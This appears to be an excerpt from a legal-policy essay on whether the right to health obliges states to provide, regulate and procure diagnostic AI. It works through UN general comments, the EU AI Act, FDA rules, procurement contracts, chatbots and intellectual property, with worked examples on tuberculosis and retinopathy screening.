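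Prince and colleagues derive two duties from this. A state must not restrict medical AI unnecessarily through regulation, and it must invest in medical AI when it can afford to. Both duties apply only if the AI improves health or access compared with existing care, at a reasonable cost, and after the state has weighed it against other rights. Prince and colleagues do not put AI ahead of safe food and water, and they think that much of their analysis applies to high-income countries. They also accept that a state may choose another method with the same benefits.

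If a ministry may send a radiologist, train nurses or buy software, whichever works, its duty is the familiar one to provide good care with the money it has. This greatly weakens the claim that a state must provide AI because it is efficient. A state has a duty to provide AI specifically only when nothing else will do. Few diagnostic tools meet that condition, because a person can do the same work, such as reading a chest X-ray. The argument for a duty is strongest for remote clinics that may have no realistic prospect of ever getting such a person.

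The comparison with vaccines also has limits. In *General Comment No. 14* (2000), the Committee names immunisation and treats it as comparable in priority to the core obligations, but says nothing similar about software. A vaccine trial can count how many people fall ill, whereas a diagnostic tool helps only if treatment follows. Software, unlike a vaccine, may also change several times after its trial. The comparison still shows how a state can come to owe a new technology once its benefits are proven and its price is low enough.

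### The right to benefit from science

Article 15(1)(b) of the Covenant recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". This text is binding, and it supports a claim to medical AI more directly than Article 12, which Prince and colleagues mainly rely on.

The Committee interprets the right to benefit from scientific progress in *General comment No. 25* (2020), which is not binding. Paragraph 70 says that states must, to the maximum of their resources, make available to everyone "all the best available applications of scientific progress" necessary for the highest attainable standard of health. Besides the core obligation to ensure access to applications "critical" to the right to health, paragraph 52 requires states to eliminate laws that "unjustifiably limit access" to goods and services related to science. The Committee counts medical applications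 and information technology among the applications of science, so diagnostic software qualifies as one.

The words "necessary" and "critical" limit when the right can require a state to provide medical AI. It is critical for a man with a cough to find out whether he has tuberculosis, but he could find out through either software that reads his X-ray or a sputum test. If the ministry can test everyone with a cough, it has met the need without AI. If the laboratory can test only a fifth of them, some way of choosing whom to test becomes necessary, and the case for requiring the software is much stronger. The state therefore owes the diagnosis, and its circumstances determine whether it needs AI to provide it.

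How much weight this interpretation deserves is also debatable. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann (2024) argue in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the influence of General Comment 25 depends on the quality of its reasoning, including how well the Committee followed accepted methods of treaty interpretation. They conclude that the comment is not a comprehensive interpretation and that states, courts and the Committee will have to work out the details. Porsdam Mann later co-wrote the argument for a duty to provide AI. *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health*, the introduction to a collection of articles, adds that no health question involves the right to science alone, so people will inevitably disagree about how to balance it with other rights.

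Prince and colleagues build on an earlier claim, which they describe as a duty of states to make available AI that maximises patients' health. The work they cite is Ho's *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* (2023). Ho repeats the Committee's words about the best available applications, then infers that national health plans should give priority to safe and effective medical devices. But in its sentence about national health plans, the Committee asks states to prefer generic drugs to brand-name ones, to make better use of their money. A preference for cheaper copies of proven drugs is weak support for buying new software, so the case for buying it has to rest on the more general words of paragraph 70.

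### Whether the standard rises everywhere at once

In paragraph 9 of General Comment 14, the Committee says that the notion of the highest attainable standard of health itself takes account of "a State's available resources". Money therefore affects what the standard is, as well as how soon a state must reach it. Prince and colleagues write that the standard "is not relative" between rich and poor countries. Their claim would fit a shared goal that states reach at different speeds, but the Committee's text fits that idea less well.

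Suppose Sweden proves that software improves breast screening, and Lesotho cannot afford it. If the standard is the same everywhere, Lesotho now falls short of it, although its poverty may excuse this. On the Committee's wording, Lesotho does not fall short until it can afford the software. Lesotho need not buy the software this year under either standard, but a court's answer to whether patients there have less than the Covenant promises would depend on which standard it applied. Prince and colleagues say elsewhere that their arguments apply relative to each country's resources, which is closer to the Committee's view.

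They also name only two minimum core obligations, which a state must meet whatever its finances: avoiding discrimination and having a national health plan. Paragraph 43 of General Comment 14 lists six.

They limit the core to two cheap obligations, but they also call its threshold "essentially movable" and expect it to rise as better care becomes feasible and cost-effective. General Comment 14 allows no excuse for missing the core, so if the core rose automatically with technology, a poor country could be in breach simply because a company abroad had launched a better product. A core of only those two obligations avoids this absurd result but excludes AI.

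The rule on essential drugs may offer a better way to update the minimum that states must provide. States must provide the drugs that the World Health Organization (WHO) defines as essential "from time to time", so a body of experts decides when to add to the list. WHO's recommendation on software for reading tuberculosis X-rays is the nearest equivalent for a diagnostic tool, but it only permits programmes to use the software.

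A state that accepts the duty still needs to know what to provide. Prince and colleagues say that people have no right to a particular product, just as nobody has a right to Panadol, a brand of the painkiller paracetamol, so the right would be to a class of tools. But every brand of paracetamol contains the same drug, while two programs for reading X-rays may perform quite differently. An enforceable right would therefore need a deadline and a measure of performance, such as finding at least 80 of every 100 tuberculosis cases among local patients. Once a court or ministry has set those, it has little reason to care whether the state uses AI to meet them.

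### What the evidence measures

Both duties depend on AI improving care, so the evidence for that matters. Prince and colleagues cite many studies, but most of their figures describe costs or accuracy, which don't directly measure whether patients recover.

| Figure they cite | What it measures |
|---|---|
| US$60 billion to US$120 billion in yearly savings from AI in hospital operations | Estimated spending within five years |
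| A 791 per cent return on radiology software | Money saved over five years, mainly through radiologists' time |
| Up to 85 per cent lower testing costs | The performance of a program that chooses diagnostic tests |
| 97.13 per cent accuracy for a wrist sensor | How well a system classifies patients' vital signs |
| Lower rates of false alarms and missed cancers in breast screening | How accurately a program reads mammograms |
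| Longer sleep and half as much wandering at night | The health of one person with dementia in a smart home, reported in 2008 |

The savings also depend on having radiologists whose time the software can save. The fairness argument concerns remote places with few or no radiologists, where the software adds the cost of scans, referrals and treatment that nobody was paying for before. That spending may be well worth it, but a rural ministry can learn almost nothing about its own budget from a 791 per cent return at a large hospital.

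The better evidence is mixed. The Swedish breast-screening trial gives good support to the view that AI can make screening more efficient, but the English lung cancer trial and the Kenyan trial of a language model showed no clear gain for patients. The condition that AI must improve care would therefore exclude some tools that perform well on accuracy tests, which strengthens the argument if states apply the condition strictly.

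### Objections and replies

Prince and colleagues answer a 2023 chapter by Echeverría, who argues that AI can undermine the social side of the right to health through inaccuracy, unexplained results and threats to privacy. They reply that these harms depend on poor regulation, that existing care is also biased and inaccurate, and that the technology is improving. The comparison with existing care is fair. The argument from improvement is weaker because, although AI has improved a great deal, a ministry has to judge the product it can buy, in the clinics where it will run.

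The Leaflet's *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Health* lists discriminatory treatment of minorities, unreliable clinical tools and a widening digital divide among the harms that have already occurred. If good regulation is what prevents these harms, the argument for a duty to provide AI depends on regulation as much as it counts against too much of it.

Prince and colleagues present this as an objection about the social determinants of health, but bias and unexplained results are faults in care, not social conditions such as housing or income. Their discussion of the environment is more relevant to social determinants. They concede that AI that slightly improves health in industrialised countries would be hard to justify if it reduced the supply of fresh water for more vulnerable people elsewhere.

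Another objection is that states should provide basic services first. Some reply that this is a false choice, because AI may be the cheapest way to deliver a basic service, such as diagnosis in a place where building a hospital would cost too much. That is true of some tools, but a ministry with a fixed budget still has to choose, because it can't spend the same $1 million on both software licences and nurses. Those who give this reply also require AI to be cost-effective, which is a better answer because it lets the ministry compare the two.

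The cost objection is strongest in poor countries, as an example from Prince and colleagues shows. Researchers in Singapore built software that grades MRI scans for lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back that can be disabling. The software speeds up radiologists' work. Prince and colleagues think it could matter more in communities with few or no specialists, where it could identify patients early for referral. But they acknowledge that it would need further training on local scans, and that many poorer countries have too few digital images for this, or lack scanners and trained technicians.

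A country without MRI scanners does not need a plan for AI that reads MRI scans, although some argue that a state must plan for AI even if it cannot afford it. The country first needs to decide whether scanners should come before other equipment, and the software may be obsolete by the time the scanners arrive.

They take more seriously the worry that remote patients will get machines while city patients get doctors. They cite the unequal standards that Kempt, Freyer and Nagel describe, and also Daus (2025), who argues that serving remote communities through AI may damage patients' self-respect. A system that does not properly recognise patients, particularly one with racial bias, can make them feel that they count for less. Accuracy figures do not measure this harm, and better software would only partly remove it.

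In reply, Prince and colleagues accept slightly lower quality where many more people gain access to care, and they want communities to decide such trade-offs through democratic discussion. They cite a 2016 WHO estimate that the world would be short of 18 million health workers by 2030, and think remote communities are unlikely ever to have the same resources as cities. This is probably realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the standard of health is the same in the city and the countryside. If the gap is permanent, a ministry could not defend the software there as a temporary step, and would have to keep justifying it by comparison with the care those patients would otherwise get.

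They say that governments choose how to protect patients' data, so privacy breaches are not inevitable. They add that the claim to medical AI may depend on accepting new risks to privacy and confidentiality. These statements are compatible only if the state keeps the risks small and can show that the benefit is worth them. A program that works without sending images abroad would be preferable to an equally accurate one that sends them.

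### When regulation keeps useful tools from patients

If a state must not restrict AI unnecessarily, excessive regulation can itself breach the right to health. The Committee's General Comment 14 supports this in principle, since its examples of violations include laws or policies that interfere with the enjoyment of any component of the right. They also include failing to regulate companies, so a state can breach the right by regulating too little as well as too much.

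In General Comment 25, the Committee applies the Covenant's limitation clause, Article 4, to restrictions on the benefits of science. The state must set these restrictions by law and use the least restrictive means that works, and the burdens should not outweigh the benefits. The Committee accepts limits that guarantee a product's safety and quality. It also endorses the precautionary principle, under which a state should act against a risk of unacceptable harm even without full scientific certainty, but says this should not prevent beneficial scientific progress. Under these rules, a state would find it hard to defend a ban on all programs that interpret scans, but easy to defend a requirement to test each one first.

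Prince and colleagues criticize the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a system is, for giving no weight to the benefits of medical AI. They rely on the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that lawmakers considered the likelihood and severity of harm but did not weigh them against the good a system might do. Prainsack and Forgó make a similar criticism in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, but they think the Act could hinder new technology and also fail to protect the public.

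The technology trade association CCIA also took up the argument in a press release, *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), which promoted Ebers's study and its warning about overregulation and compliance costs. Lighter rules would save companies money whether or not they helped patients. That does not make the criticism wrong, and the study also found that the Act contains tools for correcting the problem. Molbæk-Steensig and Scheinin (2025), in *Human rights and Artificial Intelligence in healthcare-related settings*, also see AI as a promising way to fulfil the right to health, but ask whether the new EU legislation covers all the human rights concerns.

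Regulators can answer that they weigh benefits under other laws. The EU's medical device rules cover diagnostic software and let a manufacturer show that a product's benefits outweigh certain risks. It is less clear whether the same reasoning works under the AI Act, for example to justify a very accurate program whose results nobody can explain. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) gives official answers to questions about how the two sets of rules fit together. The criticism therefore shows a gap in one law but does not hold for risk-based regulation in general.

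American practice supports the regulators. In 1997, Congress created the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices so that patients could get them earlier. Ho describes an FDA proposal to let manufacturers set out planned changes to a program in advance, so that the program can improve after approval under agreed controls. Ho considers ordinary approval poorly suited to programs that keep learning and wants regulators to involve patients and clinicians more, but proposes to supplement risk-based rules rather than replace them.

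A regulator could weigh the harm of delaying new software against the harm of using it untested. In a hypothetical district with 500 tuberculosis cases a year, the present method finds 250. New software would find 450 if it works as promised, but only 150 if it works poorly with the local X-ray machines. A rule requires a three-month test before the software replaces the present method. If the software is good, the district misses 50 cases during the test that the software would have found. If it is bad and the ministry skips the test, the district finds 100 fewer cases a year until somebody notices.

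If bad software would go unnoticed for three years, the test prevents more missed cases than it causes whenever the chance that the software is bad exceeds one in seven. If staff would notice within a year, that chance has to exceed one in three. A regulator has to weigh possible harm against possible benefits, because considering only one of them would mean requiring the test always or never. Requiring the test is less of a burden if the ministry runs the software alongside the current method, because patients then get some of the benefit during the test.

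### What would trigger the duty for one eye-screening tool

IDx-DR, since renamed LumeneticsCore, is a good test case for the argument. In April 2018 it became the first AI diagnostic system of its kind when the FDA authorised it to detect diabetic retinopathy in adults without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff photograph the patient's eyes and upload the pictures, and the program reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

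The FDA relied on a trial of 900 people with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. According to Ho, the tool met the sensitivity and specificity targets set in advance, and the FDA found that its probable benefits outweighed its probable risks. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a missed case. The authorised version could not assess the most severe forms, which need urgent treatment, and the developer had switched off its ability to keep learning.

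That evidence justifies letting the tool onto the market. A duty to provide it also requires evidence that patients in a particular country would lose something important without it. Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes attend clinics that have no eye specialist, and 1,000 of them need treatment to protect their sight. The table compares three services, using the examination rate for ordinary referral from the American trial of eye screening described earlier and the attendance rates from the Rwandan one. It assumes that graders and software each find 90 per cent of cases.

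| Service | People needing treatment who have an eye examination | Found | Reach the eye clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a distant specialist | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Photographs at the clinic, human graders reply days later | 1,000 | 900 | 356 |
| Photographs at the clinic, software replies at once | 1,000 | 900 | 463 |

Compared with referral, the software gets 243 more people to treatment. Most of that gain comes from taking photographs at the clinic, which the state could do without AI. The software itself accounts for the other 107 people, an estimate based on a Rwandan result that was only just statistically significant. If the eye clinic can treat only 220 patients a year, neither the photographs nor the software helps, and the state's first duty is to expand the eye clinic.

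So a ministry would owe its patients the software only if it had evidence on four points. The tool must find roughly nine in ten cases among local patients, without doing much worse for any group. More patients must actually reach treatment, which the ministry could check by introducing the software in some clinics first. The eye clinic must have room for them. The software must also be a better use of money than the alternatives. If it costs $50,000 a year more than human graders, each of the 107 extra patients costs $467, and paying patients' bus fares might achieve more.

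It would be unreasonable to demand a trial that counts how many people go blind, because it would take many years and doctors already know that early treatment protects sight. If the four points were established and the state could afford the service, Prince and colleagues' conditions would be met. The state would then owe its patients immediate screening of that quality, though it could choose a different product.

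A rich state would have much less to prove. It already has eye clinics, and the American trial suggests that using software at ordinary appointments would reach many patients who never follow up a referral. That trial covered only young patients, so the state would still have to check whether adults respond the same way. The Covenant does not bind the United States, but IDx-DR is also certified for sale in Europe. A European government that left most of its diabetic patients unexamined would find it hard to explain why it had not tried this software or something equally good.

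## The duty to protect: regulating developers, sellers and private clinics

States that offer eye screening or X-ray reading rarely write the software themselves. A company trains, sells and later changes it, and a private clinic often uses it. Either can harm a patient without any official doing anything wrong, so the right to health includes a duty on states to protect people from the acts of others.

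### Why the state answers for a company's software

If X-ray software misses a woman's tuberculosis, she has no claim against the seller under the Covenant, because only states can join it. She may have one under national consumer or negligence law. Her complaint under the Covenant would be that the state failed to regulate the seller.

Under paragraph 35 of General Comment 14, states should control how companies market medical equipment, make sure health workers are properly trained, and keep privatisation from threatening the availability, accessibility, acceptability or quality of care. In paragraph 51 the Committee treats a failure to regulate companies, or to protect consumers from practices that damage health, as a violation. Both paragraphs are non-binding interpretation, and Article 12 does not mention companies. But a state could hardly assure medical attention to everyone, as Article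 12(2)(d) requires, if it ignored the businesses that provide much of it.

In *General comment No. 24* (2017), also non-binding, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights goes further, saying that states have a positive duty to pass laws requiring companies to carry out human rights due diligence, including in their supply chains. It asks states only to consider criminal or administrative sanctions. A government may therefore choose how to punish a careless seller, but on the Committee's reading it must require due diligence by law.

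Two of the Committee's examples of a breach are relevant to diagnostic tools: lowering the criteria for approving new medicines, where this foreseeably leads to abuses of Covenant rights, and exempting certain geographical areas from laws that protect those rights. A ministry would come close to the second if it waived all testing of X-ray software for remote clinics because they have no radiologists anyway. Accepting software there that is somewhat less accurate than a radiologist would not raise the same problem, provided the ministry had tested it and compared it with the care those patients now get.

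General Comment 25 adds that the law should make companies prevent discrimination in both the input and output of AI systems. For the X-ray software, the input is the training images and their labels, and the output is the flags. A rule about input alone would be easy to satisfy and might achieve little, because balancing the first stage of training barely changed the racial gaps in the chest X-ray models described earlier. The company should also have to measure how many sick people the software misses in each group.

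Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies themselves should respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not local law requires it. No court can enforce the Principles as such, which is why the Committee wants national law to require due diligence. The Principles are most useful where a country has no rules on medical software, because a buyer can write them into a contract.

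The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Principles to those who buy and use AI without developing it. It draws on interviews, consultations and more than 75 written submissions. The Working Group concludes that businesses are responsible for respecting human rights even when another company built the system. On this view, a private clinic could not simply refer the woman with the missed diagnosis to the developer.

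### From training data to a signed contract

If a company is developing the X-ray software to sell to the ministry, the state should require it to record during development where the images came from, which machines took them, who labelled them and whether patients agreed. If the developer is abroad, the state can demand the records as a condition of sale. Under General Comment 25, states should also set up ways of disclosing conflicts of interest when businesses fund research into their own activities. A buyer needs to know, for example, that the manufacturer co-funded and co-wrote the German breast-screening study.

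In the EU, software that its maker intends for diagnosis must be certified as a medical device, usually by an independent body that examines the maker's evidence. The AI Act will also require developers of these "high-risk" systems to give authorities documents on their internal processes and training data, tell users what the systems can and cannot do, and design them so that people can oversee them.

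The EU postponed those duties by amending the Act in Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cobalt gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Cobalt attributes the delay to technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines that were not ready.

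The EU is not a party to the Covenant, but its member states are. The postponement is hard to call a backward step on their part, because the high-risk duties had never applied and nobody has lost existing protection. States still have a duty to protect patients in the meantime. Device certification still applies, so the gap mainly concerns safeguards specific to AI, such as checks on training data. A ministry can demand these safeguards from the seller now, without waiting for 2028.

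The position after 2028 is also uncertain. The political deal of May 2026 exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the AI Act, according to Mondaq. In December 2025, the European Commission had proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. One set of rules would be simpler, and patients would lose little if it kept the checks on data and bias. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

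In the United States, which is not bound by the Covenant, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray program would need its authorisation. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse images or signals, must advise a health professional, and must let that person independently review the basis of its advice. A program that reads a clinician's notes, like the one in the Kenyan clinics, might be excluded if its maker sold it in the United States. But it is doubtful that a clinician can review the basis of the advice when a language model writes the explanation, because the explanation may not match the process that produced the advice.

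A regulator in a small country does not need to repeat all this work. It could accept a European certificate, or a place on the World Health Organization's list of X-ray products, and then require a test on local patients. The certificate alone is not enough, because the mammography software that missed about a third of the cancers on one make of machine already had that certificate.

When the ministry buys the software, it is acting itself, so it must respect and fulfil the right to health as well as protect it. Under General Comment 24, the state can also be directly responsible for a company's conduct if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control, as can happen under public contracts. If the ministry orders the seller to raise the threshold to save on laboratory tests, the ministry is responsible for the people missed as a result. If the seller raises it secretly,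 the ministry did not direct the change, so patients would have to argue that it failed to protect them, for example because the contract did not forbid the change and nobody checked.

The Working Group believes states can best prevent harm during public procurement, before anyone uses the system. It says states often fail to do so because a few large businesses dominate the market, and because officials know much less than sellers about how the systems work and have little time to question sellers' claims. In response, Chile uses standard tender language to ask suppliers for measures of statistical fairness, bias analyses and extra data protection. The EU has model contract clauses, and Rwanda's AI policy provides for training procurement staff.

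The Working Group also warns of lock-in, where a buyer cannot easily leave a supplier. In a hypothetical case, a ministry expects 500,000 X-ray readings a year under a three-year contract. Switching to another product would require a local test for about $10,500 and retraining 1,000 nurses at $100 each. The total of $110,500 is about 7 cents for each of the 1.5 million readings, so the seller cannot raise its price by much more than that before switching becomes cheaper. But if the software works only with the seller's own X-ray machines, and the ministry would have to replace 200 machines at $50,000 each, the seller could add more than $6 to a reading that now costs 80 cents. The contract should therefore require software that works with other makers' machines and images in a standard format.

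The state can also use the contract to address affordability and fair distribution. It can fix one price per reading for every district, cap later increases and oblige the seller to equip and support remote clinics first. A seller may ask for more money in return, but the ministry will then know how much it costs to reach those clinics.

### Use, updates and withdrawal

Some private clinics will use the software to diagnose patients. The Committee does not object to private health care as such, but in General Comment 24 it asks for strict regulation so that private providers do not deny people affordable and adequate care, and nobody's access to essential services depends on their ability to pay. It fears that private provision can create "new forms of socioeconomic segregation" and that providers may sacrifice quality for profit.

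For the X-ray software, a clinic's licence could require trained staff, an arrangement for confirmatory tests and the reporting of every tuberculosis case to the national register. Fees are harder to regulate, because clinics may stop offering the examination if the state sets the cap too low. The state could instead pay for part of the examination. For 100,000 coughing patients, the readings would cost $80,000 at the price paid in South Africa and Lesotho. If the software flagged 17 per cent of the patients, sputum tests would add about $179,000. The state would spend roughly $2.60 per patient, not counting the X-ray.

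Control of marketing matters at this stage too. A seller can truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90 per cent measured in hospital patients with advanced disease, and a clinic owner may assume the tool will detect disease as reliably in everyone who walks in. The state could require every advertisement to specify which kinds of patients and machines the figure came from.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty, also supports regulating private clinics. According to the Council of Europe's handbook on human rights and AI, the European Court of Human Rights reads the Convention as requiring states to have regulations that compel hospitals to safeguard patients' lives. States must also uphold high professional standards among health care providers, including private ones. The Court did not develop these duties for software, but they would naturally cover a hospital that lets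 an untested program clear patients.

Software also changes after the sale. The German mammography product was updated ten times in 20 months. In December 2022 the US Congress wrote into law the FDA's idea of letting manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes. This spares the manufacturer and the FDA a new application for each change, but the buyer still needs to know what has changed. A state should require the seller to number each version, announce changes in advance and keep the old version available until the buyer has rerun its test. The regulator should keep the list of versions, because a small private clinic is unlikely to do so.

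Withdrawing tools gets less attention than approving them, although more than 100 American health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model three years after a better one appeared. In General Comment 24, the Committee mentions revoking business licences and changing public contracts when companies abuse Covenant rights. To withdraw a faulty tool, a regulator must know which clinics use it, so the seller should have to keep a register of customers and warn them all of faults.

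The state should then look for the patients whom the tool wrongly cleared. Suppose the X-ray software cleared 20,000 coughing patients in a year and 2 per cent of them had tuberculosis. Testing all of them would cost about $210,000 and find 400 cases, or about $525 per case, compared with $5,454 per case in the screening campaign in South Africa and Lesotho. Tracing people would add to the cost, and some would already have died or found treatment. The state can recall these patients only if clinics recorded whom the software cleared, so it has to require those records from the start.

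The sudden withdrawal of a tool, for example because the company goes bankrupt, can also harm patients. A clinic with no other way to read X-rays needs a replacement. The ministry can ask the seller to leave a working copy with an independent third party, who would release it if the company stopped supporting the product.

### What the existing laws leave out

The Council of Europe has also produced a treaty on AI, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Working Group calls it the first legally binding international instrument in the field. It covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, but lets each state decide how far its measures apply to other private actors. It would therefore cover a public hospital but might not cover a private clinic. The treaty exempts national security and binds only states that have ratified it.

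| Law | What it requires for X-ray software | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical device rules | Certification that the product is safe and performs as its maker intends | Price and which clinics get it |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | Checks on training data, documentation, human oversight | Price and which clinics get it |
| US device law | FDA authorisation before sale | Price and which clinics get it; some software that advises clinicians |
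| Council of Europe AI convention | Respect for human rights, including equality, when public bodies use AI | Private clinics, unless the state chooses to include them |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Regulation of public and private hospitals to protect patients | Specific standards for software |
| European Social Charter | Accessible and effective health care, with protection for vulnerable groups | Specific standards for software |

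The first three laws regulate product quality, and the AI Act adds some provisions on discrimination. None of them addresses whether poor patients can afford the product or whether it reaches remote districts. Safety regulators are not at fault for this, since they would do their job worse if they also had to set prices. But a state that complied with all three laws could still fail to meet the core obligation in General Comment 14 to distribute health facilities, goods and services equitably.

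The European Social Charter comes closest to filling that gap. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, the Charter requires states to make health care accessible, effective and inclusive, and to protect groups such as homeless people and migrants without regular status. These duties are general, so a ministry still has to turn them into budgets and contracts.

The AI Act requires some public and private users to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, which could raise questions of access. As adopted in 2024, however, it requires this only for the stand-alone uses on its own list, so a hospital that buys X-ray software certified as a medical device does not have to carry out an assessment. The Working Group adds that the Act sets no clear limits on what may follow from an assessment, even a bad one. A ministry could close the gap for medical devices by requiring the assessment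 in its own purchasing rules.

### How far European governments have got

Fifty of the 53 member states in the World Health Organization's European Region answered a survey on AI in health care. WHO's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025) dates the survey to 2024 and 2025 and lists national strategies, legal frameworks and the use of AI among its subjects. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025) reports that 32 of the 50 countries (64 per cent) were using AI-assisted diagnostics. Only four (8 per cent) had a national strategy for AI in health, and seven more were developing one. So at least 21 of the 32 countries using AI-assisted diagnostics had no strategy and were not developing one.

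The share of countries with standards on who is liable when AI causes harm was also 8 per cent. Legal uncertainty was a barrier to adoption for 86 per cent of countries, and money was a barrier for 78 per cent. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (July 2026), Hans Kluge, WHO's regional director, adds that only one country in four trains practising health workers in AI and that almost 40 per cent have no ethical guidance on AI in health. His figures on use and strategy match those of the earlier survey, so they are not evidence that nothing has changed since.

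A larger share of countries use these tools in the EU. A follow-up report on its 27 members, using data collected from June 2024 to March 2025, found that 74 per cent, or 20 countries, used AI-assisted diagnostics, according to NDTV. That leaves 12 countries using them among the 23 others in the survey, or just over half.

These are governments' own answers, and a country counts as a user whether the software runs in one hospital or in all of them. Countries without an AI strategy can still have rules, since every EU country applies the medical device rules. The Covenant does not require a separate AI strategy. The core obligation is to have a national health strategy for the whole population, which could cover diagnostic software in a few pages. The figure on liability is more worrying, because a patient harmed by a faulty program needs to know whom to sue, and a strategy would not establish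 who is liable.

### Chatbots that nobody sells as medical devices

The man with the cough may never reach a clinic. He can describe his symptoms to a general chatbot on his phone, and it may tell him he probably has bronchitis. The chatbot is functioning as a diagnostic tool, but the rules for diagnostic tools may not cover it.

Whether European law treats software as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it for. van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights*, explain that software intended for general or lifestyle purposes could escape the device rules even if people use it for their health. The AI Act does not solve the problem, because its risk category for medical software follows the device classification. American law also defines a device by its intended use. The rule made sense when makers and users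 mostly agreed on what a product was for, as with a thermometer. But a chatbot's maker can call it a general assistant while millions of people ask it about their health.

The duty to protect applies whether or not a chatbot is classified as a medical device. General Comment 25 asks states to ensure that private companies do not spread false or misleading scientific information, and lists protection from the harm such information causes among the core obligations. On that reading, a state could not defend itself by saying that the chatbot was not a medical device.

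It is less clear what the state should do. Suppose 100,000 people who have coughed for a month ask a chatbot for advice, and 2,000 of them have tuberculosis. Without the chatbot, 1,000 of the 2,000 would go to a clinic. If the chatbot tells 90 per cent of the 2,000 to go, and everyone follows its advice, 1,800 will go. The other 200 will be falsely reassured, and about 100 of them would otherwise have gone. A ban would protect those 100 people but leave 900 others undiagnosed. If the chatbot sent only 40 per cent of the people with tuberculosis to a clinic, a ban would be better. The state therefore needs to know how often the chatbot gives people the right advice in the languages they use, but device law does not guarantee it this information and the company does not have to disclose it.

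States could require the largest providers to test their chatbots on a public set of medical cases, with particular attention to symptoms that need urgent care, and to publish the results after every major update. Full medical device rules could apply once a company advertises its chatbot for diagnosis, or once a regulator finds that people commonly use it that way, even if the maker states a different purpose. Applying those rules to every general chatbot would be clumsy, because a company that needed certification for health answers might make its product refuse all health questions, and people far from a clinic would lose the most.

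The state is more directly responsible when it supplies the chatbot. Half of the countries in the WHO/Europe survey had introduced chatbots to inform and support patients. A health ministry that puts one on its website should test it as it would any other part of the service.

### Trade secrets and patents

Regulators, buyers and patients all need information that companies may want to keep to themselves. Van Kessel and colleagues compared 53 intellectual property laws and treaties, from eight European countries, the EU and international bodies, with the health rights in human rights treaties. They found that companies can protect their training data, software and model designs in several overlapping ways. The countries were chosen for convenience, and the study covers what the laws say, not how courts have applied them.

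An inventor who gets a patent must disclose the invention in return for a limited period of exclusive use. A company can instead keep information, such as how a program was trained, protected as a trade secret until it becomes public. Under EU law, developers will have to show regulators much of this information, but regulators must usually keep it confidential. There are exceptions for a "legitimate interest" or the public interest, but Van Kessel and colleagues note that the courts will largely decide their scope. A patient group asking to see a program's test results therefore could not be sure of getting them.

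Even if the company keeps its code secret, the ministry can find out how often the X-ray software misses tuberculosis by running it on local patients. It should therefore refuse any contract that forbids it to test the product or publish the results. Some questions can be answered only with access to the company's confidential data, such as whether it also trained the software on its test images, which would inflate the accuracy it reports. An independent auditor who has promised confidentiality could check this and publish only the answer.

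Intellectual property can also limit access by keeping prices high. General Comment 25 accepts that patents encourage research but says states should prevent unreasonably high costs from undermining rights. It supports compulsory licences, under which a government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Its examples are essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks, and it does not mention software.

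Van Kessel and colleagues point out that compulsory licences can apply to any kind of patent. These licences would still help less with diagnostic software than with drugs. A chemist can make a drug from its published formula, but a licence to use a patented method does not give a programmer the trained program or the images used to train it, which are usually what the ministry wants.

Companies can argue that human rights law also protects them, because Article 15 of the Covenant recognises an author's interests in his or her scientific work. Van Kessel and colleagues trace intellectual property rights to that article, but the Committee distinguishes the author's human right from most of the entitlements in intellectual property law. A state can therefore weigh a company's trade secret as a legitimate interest, but on the Committee's reading it does not rank equally with a patient's right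 to health.

Developing a rival program may work better than a licence, because a trade secret does not stop others from reaching the same result independently. General Comment 25 encourages public funding where the market neglects a need, and calls on states to make the research data they fund accessible. Suppose a group of health ministries spent $2 million on a shared X-ray program that cost almost nothing to run. At the present price of 80 cents a reading, they would recover the money after 2.5 million readings. That would take one ministry with 500,000 readings a year five years, or five such ministries one year. They would also have to pay for updates and certification, so a commercial product might still be cheaper. Even then, the prospect of a public program would help them bargain over its price, as would access to their patients' X-rays, if the patients agreed.

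## Duties toward people in other countries

Under Article 2(1) of the Covenant, each state party undertakes to take steps "individually and through international assistance and co-operation, especially economic and technical". Several health ministries paying for a shared X-ray program would be cooperating in this way. The text is binding, but it does not specify how much a rich state owes a poor one, or whether a patient in Kenya has any claim on a government in Europe.

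The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights explains these duties in more detail in General Comment 14 and, for science, in General Comment 25. Neither comment is binding.

| Duty | Where it comes from | What it could mean for a diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assist and cooperate | Article 2(1), binding; General Comment 14, paras 38–40 and 45; General Comment 25, paras 77–79 | Paying for a local test, or training laboratory staff |
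| Do no harm to health abroad | General Comment 14, para 39 | Dropping aid terms that would drive patients away from clinics |
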